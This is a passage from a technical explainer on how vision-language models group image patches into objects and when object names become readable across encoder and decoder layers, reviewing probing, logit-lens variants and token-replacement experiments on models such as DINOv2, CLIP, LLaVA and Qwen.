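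A probe could answer many of these questions correctly by recognising categories. If one patch shows a car and the other a tree, they cannot belong to the same object. Li and colleagues tested this shortcut with a probe that first predicts a category for each patch and then multiplies the two sets of probabilities:

$$P_{\text{class}} = p^{\top}q = \sum_c p(c)\,q(c)$$

Suppose the probe gives each of two patches a probability of 0.9 for "car" and 0.1 for "boat". Multiplying the two patches' probabilities for each category and adding the products gives $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, whether the patches come from one car or two adjacent cars. Similar category probabilities therefore cannot establish that the patches are grouped into one object, which cognitive scientists call binding. A model that represents binding must distinguish a wheel and a door on the same car from that wheel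 and a door on an identical car.

The quadratic probe was more accurate than the category probe, but this might be because it made better use of differences in colour or texture, not because it could separate identical objects. To check, the group made a test image with two identical red cars, a red car of another brand and a red boat. In DINOv2's early layers, the quadratic probe joined patches with similar surfaces. In the middle layers, it mostly joined patches of the same car, and in later layers it increasingly treated all the red cars as one object.

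The encoder can tell identical objects in an image apart only by their position. Patches with the same content and position code have the same query, so they give the same attention weights to all other patches and receive the same output. Li and colleagues trained further probes to recover each patch's coordinates and found that the error rose markedly at layer 21. They suggest that the encoder uses position to keep objects separate and later discards it in favour of category.

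DINOv2-Large has its highest average accuracy at layer 18, even though its representations of near-identical objects gradually merge with depth. Such objects are probably too rare in ADE20K to affect the average much. Average accuracy can therefore rise even as the model gets worse at binding.

The car evidence comes from a few constructed images. In the single-author preprint *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) looked for the same confusion in ordinary photographs. The probe was 12 to 14 points less likely to separate two objects of the same category than two objects of different categories. The gap barely changed when Singal compared only pairs at similar distances or objects of similar size.

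Grouping also weakened with distance. For two patches of the same object that are $d$ patches apart, Singal fitted the curve

$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

For CLIP, $\lambda$ was about 7.6 patches and $c$ about 0.42. The distance-dependent part shrinks to 37 percent of its value every 7.6 patches, and only about a fifth of it would remain at 12 patches, half the width of LLaVA's grid. Singal attributes the constant $c$ to category. But to judge whether 0.42 is high, one would need to know how often the probe joins patches of *different* objects at the same distance.

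### Shuffling the grouping signal

Li and colleagues also intervened in DINOv2-Large at layer 18. They used the trained probe to isolate the part of each hidden state that the probe relies on, which they call the binding vector, and shuffled these vectors among the patches of an image. They then retrained a simple readout to mark the objects in ADE20K. The readout's overlap with the annotated areas fell from 44.1 to 39.2 percent for categories and from 35.1 to 28.2 percent for individual objects. DINO's training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675.

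In the opposite test, they strengthened the signal by moving each patch's binding vector towards the average of its object:

$$\tilde{b}_i = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{j \in O} b_j + \alpha\,b_i$$

$O$ is the set of patches in the object, and $\alpha = 1$ leaves the vectors unchanged. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives all patches of an object the same binding vector, which raised the overlap for individual objects from 35.1 to 37.0 percent. This improvement is weak evidence about the encoder because the averaging uses human-drawn outlines, which put part of the correct answer into the hidden states.

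The shuffling result is more informative, but the binding vectors may also contain category or position, which shuffling would destroy too. Shuffling an equally large, randomly chosen part of each hidden state would help separate the loss of grouping from general damage. Li and colleagues do not claim to show that grouping improves performance on later tasks. Their test also involves no language decoder, so it cannot show that a model like LLaVA uses the grouping when it answers.

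Attention inside the encoder is only weakly related to the grouping. In the middle layers, the correlation between the probe's scores and the next layer's attention weights was 0.16 to 0.20, so the scores account for about 3 to 4 percent of the variation in the weights. Li and colleagues point out that attention also serves many other purposes.

### From colours to objects

The car image suggests that the encoder groups patches first by surface, then by individual object, then by category as depth increases. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) reports a broadly similar shift in what single neurons respond to. It covers four 12-layer encoders: DINOv2, MAE, CLIP and one trained on ImageNet labels.

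Their method, CLIP-Dissect, gives each neuron a one-word label. The researchers pass 113,305 images through the encoder and record how strongly each neuron responds to each one. A separate CLIP model then compares the images with 20,000 common English words. For neuron $k$, the method chooses the word $c$ with the highest score

$$\log \mathbb{E}\left[p(c \mid B_k)\right] - \lambda \log p(c)$$

$B_k$ is the set of images that activate the neuron most. The first term is high if the word fits these images, and the subtraction favours specific words over words that fit almost any image. A neuron that responds most to lawns and limes might get the label "green".

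The group kept only neurons whose score was above the average for their layer, about 320 of 768, and sorted their labels into categories. Colours were the largest category in the first layer but had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were common in the early and middle layers, while objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. The number of different labels roughly doubled with depth. In the first layer of the encoder trained on labels, 19 neurons shared the label "green", while most labels in later layers occurred only once or twice.

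CLIP had the highest share of object labels in most layers. In its late layers, about a quarter of the labelled neurons had activity labels, such as golf or cooking. The group attributes these activity labels to the captions that CLIP learned from.

The labels describe whole images, so a neuron labelled "dog" does not show which patches make up the dog. The labels are also limited evidence of what a neuron responds to. In an earlier user study of CLIP-Dissect, people judged roughly 55 to 80 percent of its labels to fit. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, and an encoder can represent an object through a combination of neurons that have no clear label. A layer whose neurons mostly have colour labels may therefore still contain information about objects.

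These results may also explain why CLIP's grouping accuracy changes so little with depth. A probe could group patches by colour in an early layer and by category in a late one, with similar accuracy in both. Nobody has tested this explanation, but one could by training probes on pairs of objects that share a colour.

### Object information across layers and heads

Most methods for finding objects in DINO use only its last layer. Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026) examined all layers in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*. Instead of the class vector's attention, they compared patches with one another, using the queries, keys and values of every head:

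$$A_r = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\tilde{r}\,\tilde{r}^{\top}}{\tau}\right), \qquad r \in \{q, k, v\}$$

The tilde marks vectors scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the result distinguishes similar from dissimilar patches. Two patches are close in $A_q$ if they attend to similar information, in $A_k$ if they match similar queries, and in $A_v$ if they pass on similar content.

Object-DINO averages the three matrices for each head and sorts all heads into five clusters. It then selects the cluster with the most heads from the last layer, on the assumption that object information is most concentrated there. The method needs no annotations or further training.

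The group inserted the selected heads into TokenCut, an existing method that separates an image's foreground from its background. They measured CorLoc, the share of images in which the resulting box overlapped an annotated one by more than half. The results below are for DINOv3, a later member of the family.

| Source of the patch similarities | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO 20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenCut: keys of all last-layer heads | 26.0 | 30.3 | 19.8 |
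| Selected heads, last layer only | 27.5 | 31.4 | 20.5 |
| Selected heads, all layers | 30.8 | 36.0 | 23.4 |

With DINOv2, the full method gained between 7.8 and 12.4 points. Most of DINOv3's gain came from heads outside the last layer, which supports the claim that object information is spread over the network. But most of these heads were still in the last few layers. In a 24-layer encoder, ten of the strongly active heads were in the last layer, five in the layer before it and one in the layer before that. The selection rule may contribute to this pattern, because an early head that grouped patches differently from the last layer would probably fall into another cluster.

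Object-DINO also only separates foreground from background. Two dogs on a lawn would both be foreground, so CorLoc cannot show whether the encoder distinguishes them. Rawlekar and colleagues did not test CLIP, which they leave for future work.

### Patches that contain information about other objects

If an encoder kept objects fully separate, a patch of a dog would contain no information about a chair in the same image. Khajuria, Dias and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders*. They used 16,288 photographs that each contain a primary object, such as a cat or dog, and a secondary one, such as a chair, bench, couch or bed. They then used linear probes to identify each object from its own patches and from the other object's patches.

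The group defines two measures:

$$M_1 = A_{ss}, \qquad M_2 = \frac{A_{sp}}{A_{pp}}$$

$A_{ss}$ is the accuracy of identifying the secondary object from its own patches. $A_{sp}$ is the accuracy of identifying the primary object from the secondary object's patches, and $A_{pp}$ is the accuracy of identifying the primary object from its own. An $M_2$ near 1 means that the dog can be identified from the couch's patches almost as accurately as from its own.

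The encoders mixed objects heavily. In the last layer of the smaller CLIP transformer, the primary object could be identified from patches of the secondary one with 88 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Patches from random places in the image gave 84 percent, although some of them will have been on the primary object. In a convolutional version of CLIP, where information travels less freely across the image, the figures were 80 and 72 percent.

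Naming can therefore succeed across most of the image, even where the patches belong to other objects.

In the larger CLIP transformer, unlike in the other encoders, the class vector identified objects better than the objects' own patches did. LLaVA-1.5 uses a higher-resolution version of this transformer but leaves out the class vector, so its decoder has to work with the patches, from which a linear probe recovers object names less well. Li and colleagues could still recover grouping from the patches of the same type of encoder.

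### Guarding against a probe that learns the task itself

Khajuria and colleagues caution that a probe may distinguish cats from dogs using a single feature, such as ear shape, in which case its success would be little evidence of how the encoder represents the rest of the animal. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because the information may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot read. To check that their results did not depend on easy distinctions, the group trained further probes to distinguish 20 other kinds of object. Across the nine encoders, these probes' accuracy on objects not mentioned in the photographs' captions correlated strongly with $M_1$ (0.94).

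Cues outside the object can help a probe too. If most cats in the photographs were on couches, a probe could identify the cat by recognising the couch, so Khajuria and colleagues balanced how often each combination occurred. In tests of grouping, the distance between patches is a similar cue, because patches of the same object tend to be close together. Researchers can remove this cue by choosing same-object and different-object pairs with the same distribution of distances.

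The probe may also learn the task from its training examples instead of reading the answer from the hidden states. The full quadratic probe for DINOv2-Large has about half a million independent weights, which give it ample capacity to do this. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for language models called a control task. They assigned each word an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are unrelated to the words' meaning or grammar, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

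For example, a large probe might score 90 percent on the real task and 85 on the control, while a small one scores 84 and 60. The large probe is more accurate, but its selectivity is only 5 points, compared with 24 for the small one. The small probe's result is therefore better evidence about the encoder.

A useful control for grouping is to train the probe with object outlines from a different photograph. The outlines keep realistic shapes and distances but no longer match the image. If the probe still beats the majority baseline on new images, it has learned that nearby patches usually belong to the same object.

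Simple baselines help separate what the probe adds from what was already easy to read from the hidden states. Li and colleagues found that a single threshold on the distance between two patches' hidden states gave 77.2 percent accuracy, 4.6 points more than always answering "different". If the same threshold works about as well for CLIP, less than 6 of CLIP's 10.3 points come from anything beyond this similarity. An untrained encoder with the same architecture would be another useful baseline, because its hidden states still carry colour and position, which may be enough to group many patches correctly.

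## Reading object names from image tokens in the language decoder

An encoder can group a dog's patches, but only the language decoder produces words. Researchers can therefore test at which decoder layer the word "dog" becomes readable from the image tokens, usually with the logit lens.

### The logit lens step by step

After its last layer, the decoder multiplies the hidden state at the final position by a matrix, called the unembedding matrix, to get a score (a logit) for every word piece in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to hidden states from earlier layers. A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced it for text models in *interpreting GPT* (2020). For image token $i$ after layer $l$, the readout is

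$$p_i^l = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_i^l)\right)$$

The matrix $W_U$ has one row per word piece, and Norm is the normalisation that the decoder applies to its last hidden state. Some papers, including that of Neo and colleagues, omit Norm from the formula. Norm can change which word piece ranks first because it rescales each entry of the hidden state by a separate learned factor, so a paper should state whether the readout included it.

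Suppose hidden states have only two entries, the vocabulary has only three words, and we leave out the normalisation. The rows are (1, 1) for "dog", (1, 0) for "fur" and (0, 1) for "grass". A patch with the hidden state (2, 1) gets logits of 3, 2 and 1. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the patch decodes to "dog". If the patch's hidden state at an earlier layer were (1.5, −0.5), its logits would be 1, 1.5 and −0.5, and it would decode to "fur".

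A readout for one patch on the dog's back, in a decoder with 32 layers, might look like this (the values are invented, and layer 0 is the decoder's input):

| Layer | Highest-scoring pieces | Rank of "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a comma, a line break, "the" | 9,400 |
| 10 | "at", a bracket, "ing" | 2,100 |
| 18 | "fur", "brown", "soft" | 38 |
| 26 | "dog", "pu", "fur" | 1 |
| 32 | "and", a comma, "dog" | 3 |

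Counting only the top-ranked vocabulary token would find the name only at layer 26, while accepting any rank up to 50 would already find it at layer 18.

The lens would not obviously work on image tokens, because training rewards the decoder for predicting the next word only at text positions. Neo and colleagues were surprised to find readable words at image positions.

### How many patches decode to the object's name

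Neo and colleagues measured this in LLaVA-1.5 with 170 photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with outlined objects. They chose objects of 20,000 to 30,000 pixels, roughly half the width of the image and a third of its height. For each photograph, they found the layer at which the largest share of the object's image tokens decoded to its class name. The share at that layer averaged 23.7 percent. The layer's position averaged 25.7 out of 33, a count that appears to include the decoder's input.

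In Qwen2-VL-2B, the figure was 6.5 percent on 253 photographs, at an average best layer of 25.1 of 29. In both models, names are most readable at about 80 to 90 percent of the decoder's depth, but even there, most of an object's tokens do not decode to its name.

Choosing the best layer separately for each photograph inflates these scores, much like scoring a layer on the images used to select it. If the scores of 33 layers were independent noise with a mean of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest would average about 16 percent. The inflation is smaller for real layers, because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states and tend to make errors on the same photographs. If the scores of every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.75, for instance, the highest would average about 13 percent.

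No single layer, applied to all 170 photographs, can therefore score higher than 23.7 percent, because each photograph's score at that layer is at most the score at its own best layer. Plotting the average score at every layer avoids the problem.

The position of the best layer is harder to explain by chance, because it averages 25.7 and noise would put the average near the middle of the stack. Individual photographs could still peak far from that average. For example, peaks at layers 20 and 31 average 25.5.

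To judge whether 23.7 percent is high, we would also want to know how often tokens outside the object decode to its name. Khajuria and colleagues could identify a cat from the patches of the couch it was on, so some of the couch's tokens might decode to "cat" too.

The late peak is also surprising because Fan and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered GQA questions almost as well when they removed all image tokens from layer 26 onwards. Names are then most readable at about the depth where the model can answer almost as well without the tokens. Perhaps the text positions collect information about the object earlier, in a form that the logit lens cannot decode.

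### Does naming happen late, or does the lens only work late?

The logit lens compares every hidden state with the vectors the decoder uses for its output. A low score at layer 5 may mean that the image token doesn't yet contain information about the object's name, or that it contains this information in another format. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested the second possibility by comparing image tokens with words in context.

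They first passed 2.99 million short image descriptions through the decoder as plain text, without any images. At eight layers, they stored the hidden states of the words, keeping at most 20 contexts for each word piece. They then compared each image token with all the stored states:

$$s = \cos\left(h_i^{l'},\; r_{j,t}^{l}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{l'}$ is the hidden state of image token $i$ at layer $l'$, and $r_{j,t}^{l}$ is the stored state of word $t$ in description $j$ at layer $l$. Layers $l$ and $l'$ can differ. The method returns the words with the highest similarity, along with the descriptions they came from. For a patch on a tall building, the closest match was "stories" in a description of a building with many stories, where the context shows that the word means floors.

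The group built nine models by combining three language models with three image encoders and training only the connector between them. For each model and layer, they retrieved five words for each of 100 image patches. GPT-5 then judged whether at least one of the five fitted the patch and its immediate surroundings. Its judgments agreed substantially with people's on 1,020 cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

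The table compares three lenses. The averages also include six existing models, such as LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Lens | What it compares the image token with | Readable image tokens by layer, nine models | Average, 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding lens | The decoder's input vectors for word pieces | 34–62% with OLMo from the input onwards, 20–50% with Llama 3, under 20% with Qwen2 | 32% |
| Logit lens | The decoder's output vectors for word pieces | Under 25% in early layers, 60–80% with OLMo at layers 24 and 30 | 24% |
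| LatentLens | Stored states of words in descriptions | Mostly 60–85% at all layers, about 53% at the last layer in some OLMo versions | 68% |

Readable content seems to appear late with the logit lens, but LatentLens detects it from the start. Tuned Lens, which adds a learned correction for each layer, did no better than the ordinary logit lens.

LatentLens found readable content in 55 to 62 percent of image tokens on average for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. For two larger models, LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, it found readable content in only 33 to 35 percent, which was still more than the other two lenses found.

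These percentages are not directly comparable with Neo and colleagues' 23.7 percent, even though the logit lens averages 24 percent here. Neo and colleagues required the class name to be the top result on an object patch, whereas Krojer and colleagues accepted any of five words for any patch, including words for colours, abstract associations and things elsewhere in the image.

LatentLens may also have an advantage in this test. Its words come from Visual Genome, a collection of descriptions of photographs, so many of them, such as "tree", "man" and "sky", fit a lot of photographs by chance. The logit lens chooses from the full vocabulary, which includes punctuation and word fragments. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of descriptions may affect their results. A good check would be to have GPT-5 judge words retrieved for a different photograph. The size of the collection matters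 less, since three of the models averaged 67 percent with only 1 percent of it and 72 percent with all of it.

We can also expect object information at the decoder's input for a reason that doesn't depend on any lens. In LLaVA, the photograph enters the decoder only once, as input vectors. The image tokens at layer 26 are computed from these vectors and some fixed text, so anything about the photograph that distinguishes a dog from a suitcase at layer 26 must already be in the input vectors. The decoder can link this information to a word and change its format, but it can't obtain new information about the photograph.

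Krojer and colleagues also found that image tokens, even at the decoder's input, tended to be closest to word states from the middle layers, such as layer 8 or 16. The connector thus seems to produce vectors that resemble words the decoder has already processed in context. This would explain why both the input vectors and the output vectors match early image tokens poorly.

Object names therefore appear late in the logit lens largely because of the lens itself. It shows when a name becomes readable in the decoder's output format, but information about the object can be present before then.

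### Which words count as the right name

Any lens that returns words needs a rule for deciding which words are correct. The simplest rule is exact matching, but it can miss the object's name.

One difficulty is that decoders work with word pieces. Neo and colleagues found "swe" and "diam" at image tokens on a patterned sweater, presumably the beginnings of "sweater" and "diamond". Huang and Wang (2026) describe in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* how Qwen3-VL has a single piece for "bicycle" with a space before it, but splits the word into "b" and "icycle" without the space. Counting every "b" as a bicycle would also count bears and buses. Counting only complete words avoids this, but excludes objects whose names never fit into a single piece.

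Synonyms cause a similar problem. A patch showing a dog could decode to "puppy", "animal" or the Chinese word for dog. In Huang and Wang's example of a Canadian flag, the country's English name ranked first, its Chinese name third and "Canadian" seventh. Neo and colleagues also found Chinese and Korean words for "year" and "month" on image tokens, although their question was in English. Parts and attributes are harder to classify, because a word like "fur" may indicate that the model has identified a dog but would also fit a coat.

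The logit lens can also return a likely next word. For one token of an image containing written text, Krojer and colleagues found that LatentLens returned "couch" but the logit lens returned "potato", presumably because "couch potato" is a common phrase. Because the unembedding matrix is meant to predict the next word, an incorrect readout may be a plausible continuation of what the token represents.

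A longer list of accepted words catches more of these cases but also produces more accidental matches. Applying the same list to patches from photographs without the object gives an estimate of how many matches are accidental.

Another solution is to compare the correct word with plausible alternatives, as Veikherman and colleagues do. Their method, VELens, uses the logit lens to rank the vocabulary for an image token and computes

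$$s_l(k) = \frac{1}{|T^-|}\sum_{u \in T^-}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{rank}_l(k,u) > r_l(k,T^+)\right]$$

$T^+$ contains the accepted forms of the correct word, and $r_l(k,T^+)$ is the best rank among them for token $k$ at layer $l$. $T^-$ contains the competing words, and the score is the share of them that rank below the correct word. Suppose a patch is yellow and "yellow" ranks 40th, while "red" ranks 15th, "black" 120th, "blue" 900th and "green" 3,000th. The score is then 0.75, although the patch would fail an exact-match test.

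VELens combines the scores for an annotated region into one number per layer and trains a small classifier on the numbers from all layers. In LLaVA-1.6-7B (another name for LLaVA-NeXT-7B), the classifier distinguished the object's region from the rest of the image with an AUROC of 0.90. A method that keeps only the highest logit-lens probability across all tokens and layers reached 0.53, barely above chance. Taking the maximum is again a likely cause, because the region outside the object usually has more tokens and therefore more chances of a high value.

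### Following a name through the encoder and the decoder

Huang and Wang looked for object names in both the encoder and the decoder, using a lens with a separate conversion for each layer. It extends the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced for text models in 2026. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the hidden states would affect the decoder's final states at the text positions, and averaged this over many images and questions. The result is a matrix $J_l$, which converts a hidden state from layer $l$ into the format of the last layer:

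$$\text{score}_l(w) = u_w^{\top}\,\text{Norm}\left[J_l\,(h - \mu_l)\right]$$

Here $u_w$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for word $w$, and $\mu_l$ is the average hidden state over a set of ordinary photographs. Without the subtraction of $\mu_l$, words such as "photo" and "image" ranked near the top for almost every picture. If $J_l$ left the hidden state unchanged and $\mu_l$ were zero, the formula would be the ordinary logit lens.

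They showed Qwen3-VL-8B four images of each of 32 kinds of object from THINGS, a collection of object photographs, without asking a question. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states of all patches or image tokens and recorded the best rank of any form of the object's full name that fits in a single token. The name became more readable towards the end of the encoder and stayed about as readable through the connector. It became less readable at the start of the decoder and was most readable in the later decoder layers.

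The name was already fairly readable in the encoder, so someone who examined only the decoder would wrongly conclude that it emerges late.

The dip at the start of the decoder may occur because the lens is less accurate there. $J_l$ averages the effects of small changes, which may be a poor summary of what dozens of layers do to a hidden state. Huang and Wang mention R-Lens, a modified Jacobian lens for text models that revealed some concepts at earlier layers than the original did. The dip cannot mean that the model lost the information and then recovered it, although in Qwen3-VL, DeepStack could still supply some information after the input.

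The pattern did not hold across all nine models. The decoder's later layers gave better readouts than the encoder in the Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 families. Readouts were weak throughout DeepSeek-VL2 Small, and in the largest DeepSeek-VL2 model they improved and then fell sharply in the last few layers.

Averaging over the whole image also discards the object's location. Huang and Wang therefore applied the encoder lens to single patches in two example scenes, and coloured each patch by the best-scoring word from a short list. The region of a plant pot was labelled "cup" at encoder layer 18 and "plant" at layer 25. They coloured a patch whenever its best word ranked among the top 10,000, so the maps show which listed word fits best, even where none fits well.

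In *Reading Images Like Texts*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) removed the encoder's later layers and passed the output of encoder layer $l$ straight to the connector and the decoder. They then applied the ordinary logit lens at decoder layer 25 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, where readable words were most common. Repeating this for every encoder layer shows which words the decoder can derive from a partly processed image. (This is a different group from the one that tested grouping with IsSameObject.)

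With only the first few encoder layers kept, most tokens decoded to punctuation or spaces. On 50 GQA images, attribute words such as "fur" and "yellow" became more common from encoder layer 5 and peaked around layer 15. Their number then dropped suddenly, and object names such as "bear" took their place.

The group also used the readouts to answer POPE's questions about whether an object is present, counting any match with the object's name or a synonym as a "yes". Accuracy stayed at or below about 50 percent until around encoder layer 12, when it began to rise. Half of POPE's correct answers are "no", so a method that finds no object names would score 50 percent.

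The weakness of this experiment is the connector, which was trained to convert the output of the full encoder. An early layer may contain an object's identity in a form that the connector converts badly. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say that training a connector for each layer would be more rigorous. They argue that the connector should still work, because each encoder layer adds to the hidden state, so the full output includes what the early layers contributed.

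That argument is only partly convincing. If early layers add 5 to an entry and later layers subtract 4, the connector learns to interpret a value of 1. A truncated encoder gives it 5 instead, so it may produce nonsense even though the 5 is part of the normal sum.

Still, the order from attributes to objects matches Dorszewski and colleagues' single-neuron labels, which shifted from colours to objects with depth. Huang and Wang, whose lens has a separate conversion for each encoder layer, also found names more readable late in the encoder. The three methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is better evidence than any single result that object categories become explicit in the encoder's later layers.

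### When a readable name does not reach the answer

If a photograph shows a dog and a ball, both names may be readable from the image tokens whatever the question. The model still has to select the right one at the position where it produces its answer.

Huang and Wang tested this selection with 100 COCO photographs. They chose three objects in each photograph and asked Qwen3-VL-8B one question about each object, describing it without naming it. They applied their lens to the last position before the answer and counted a layer as successful only if the requested object's name outranked the other two for all three questions. A layer unaffected by the question would rank the names the same way each time and so always fail. The success rate was close to zero in the early decoder layers and rose sharply in later ones. It rose much less with a plain grey image, so the questions' wording does not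 explain most of the increase.

They also tested whether such readable concepts affect the answer. They showed the model a Canadian flag, asked for the country's capital, and replaced the part of the hidden state related to Canada with the corresponding part for Australia. The answer changed from "Ottawa" to "Canberra". Across many pairs of flags, nearly all capitals changed this way when the edit used five vocabulary directions per country, which an algorithm had chosen to reproduce the hidden state. Fewer than half changed when the edit used only names and spellings of the countries. Decoding a name therefore captures only some of the information that the model uses.

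Removing the country directions, however, disrupted few of the model's correct answers about capitals. The model seems to have other ways of reaching the same answer, so editing a part of it can change an answer even when the model doesn't need that part to answer correctly.

Veikherman and colleagues studied how often a model answers wrongly even though the right information is readable. They used 6,074 photographs with annotated objects and asked about the objects' colour, material or shape. For each wrong answer, they used one probe to test whether the correct attribute was readable from the object's image tokens and another to test whether the model had located the object. The best combination of probes, with VELens for the attribute and attention for the object, had an AUROC of 0.95 in LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.91 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

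Both kinds of evidence were present in 84.4 percent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen's. Since probes make mistakes, the group also calculated a lower bound for the true share $\mu$:

$$\mu \geq 1 - \frac{P(M = 0 \mid \text{error})}{P(M_{-} = 0 \mid \text{error})}$$

$M = 0$ means that the probe detects no evidence in the original photograph, and $M_- = 0$ means that it detects none after the researchers add noise to the object. For LLaVA, $P(M = 0)$ is 15.6 percent. The reported bound of 77.5 percent implies that $P(M_- = 0)$ is about 69 percent, since $1 - 0.156/0.69$ is about 0.775. For Qwen, the bound is 61.0 percent.

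The bound assumes that when the information is truly missing, the probe fails to detect it at least as often as it does in the noisy photographs. Nobody can check this directly. If the probe often predicted "red" for fire engines from other cues, for example, it could appear to detect evidence that the model never encoded, and the bound would be too high.

"Unused" is also a broad category here, because the probe receives the object's location from an annotation while the model has to find the object itself. If the model read the colour of the wrong car, the error would count as a failure to use the evidence, even though the model may have used its image tokens properly.

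How early evidence became readable depended on the attribute and the model. In Qwen, material was readable in early layers, while colour and object evidence rose sharply near the final layers. In LLaVA, object evidence increased more gradually. These curves rely on the logit lens, so some of the late increases may again reflect its output format.

Veikherman and colleagues tested whether extra attention would let the model use the previously unused information. They increased the attention from all text tokens to the annotated object at every layer, which corrected 25.2 percent of the errors with detected evidence and 12 percent of the others. The difference supports their distinction between the two kinds of error, but about three quarters of the errors with evidence remained. Either the model needs more than extra attention to use the information, or the probe found evidence in a form that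 the model can't use.

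## Testing whether the model uses the regions it attends to

Suppose LLaVA-1.5 attends to the dog in its middle layers, the logit lens decodes "dog" from the dog's image tokens, and the model answers "dog". The answer might still have come from other tokens. Dogs are common on lawns, so the model could have inferred the answer from the grass and the question. The encoder may also have spread information about the dog to other patches. Researchers can use four kinds of intervention to find out what the answer depended on.

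### Four interventions and their controls

| Intervention | What the researcher does | What a changed answer can show | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | Replaces the object's image tokens with an average vector at the decoder's input | The answer depends on what those tokens contain | Replace a block of the same size and shape elsewhere |
| Attention knockout | Blocks attention from chosen positions to the object's tokens in chosen layers | The answer needs that route in those layers | Block as many other image tokens that receive about as much attention |
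| Hidden-state swap | Inserts hidden states from a run on a second image | The inserted states contain information that can determine the answer | Insert states from a different image with the same answer |
| Region deletion | Greys out or blurs part of the image | The answer depends on those pixels | Delete a region of the same size and shape elsewhere |

Controls are necessary because any large disturbance can spoil an answer. Attention knockout uses the mask $M$ from the attention formula to set chosen weights to zero. If the final position gives the dog's tokens 30 percent of its attention, blocking them makes the softmax multiply all its other weights by 1/0.7, or about 1.4. Blocking the same number of tokens that together receive 1 percent hardly changes the other weights. If accuracy drops only in the first case, the cause could be the altered weights rather than the loss of the dog's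 tokens. Fan and colleagues found that altered weights caused such a drop in the first two layers of LLaVA-1.5.

Swapping hidden states reduces this problem because the expected result is a specific new answer. If the inserted states come from a photograph of a cat, the model's answer should change from "dog" to "cat", and general damage is unlikely to produce that word.

The interventions also cover different parts of the network. Deleting pixels removes the object before the encoder processes the image. Replacing image tokens after the encoder has run leaves the other tokens with any information about the object that the encoder copied to them.

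### Replacing the object's image tokens

Neo and colleagues selected 4,318 COCO photographs, each with a small object that appeared only once. They replaced chosen image tokens at the input of LLaVA-1.5's decoder with the average image token from 50,000 other photographs. The model then described the photograph or said whether the object was present. For a separate set of 100 photographs, it answered an open question such as "What is on the bed?"

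The table gives the percentage of originally correct answers that became wrong.

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes-or-no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
| Object and tokens up to two away | 60 | 76.9 | 64.1 | 92.2 |
| Highest gradient attribution | 40 | 48.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
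| Random | 40 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Register tokens (unusually long vectors) | 3.1 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 |

The model clearly depended on the object's tokens. It also depended heavily on the adjacent tokens, probably because the encoder had mixed information about the object into them. Register tokens, which some researchers thought might give the decoder a summary of the whole image, had little effect.

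The sample for the descriptions seems much smaller than 4,318. Every LLaVA-1.5 percentage for that task corresponds to a whole number out of 39 or 41, so 71.8 percent probably means 28 of 39 and 2.4 percent means 1 of 41. The difference is still far too large to be due to chance. A second model, LLaVA-Phi, lost 82.9 percent of its correct descriptions, compared with 8.5 percent for random tokens.

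Neo and colleagues kept a photograph only if the model failed to identify the object after they covered it with noise. These numbers therefore come from images in which the object's pixels were already known to matter, and they don't measure how often models rely on the object in general.

The random control isn't a perfect match either. Forty scattered tokens would include only about one of the object's 12.6 tokens on average, but they would leave every other object mostly intact. A stricter control would remove a compact block of background tokens, because that would take out a whole region.

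Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, repeated the test with 2,248 objects in 1,720 COCO photographs. They asked models either to list the objects in an image or to give the coordinates of a box around one of them. They scored the boxes by averaging the success rate over three thresholds, which require the model's box and the correct box to overlap by at least 50, 70 or 90 percent of the total area they cover together.

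| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5-7B, box | LLaVA-1.5-7B, name | InternVL3.5-8B, box | InternVL3.5-8B, name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 58.1 | 72.6 | 83.3 |
| Object | 5.9 | 19.4 | 11.3 | 33.2 |
| Highest gradient attribution | 15.8 | 44.0 | 16.2 | 71.0 |
| Random | 35.1 | 56.6 | 70.5 | 83.0 |

The object covered about 8 percent of LLaVA's image tokens and somewhat more of InternVL's, so the last two rows use 8 percent for LLaVA and 16 percent for InternVL. Replacing the object's tokens lowered scores on both tasks far more than replacing random tokens did. It left LLaVA with about a third of its correct names but only a sixth of its box score.

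### What a box depends on

Schaumlöffel and colleagues also tested what the decoder needs to draw a box. They copied random tokens from inside the object into the ring of tokens around it. This made the object larger but scrambled it, so that part of an eye might end up below a mouth. The predicted boxes still grew to match the enlarged object.

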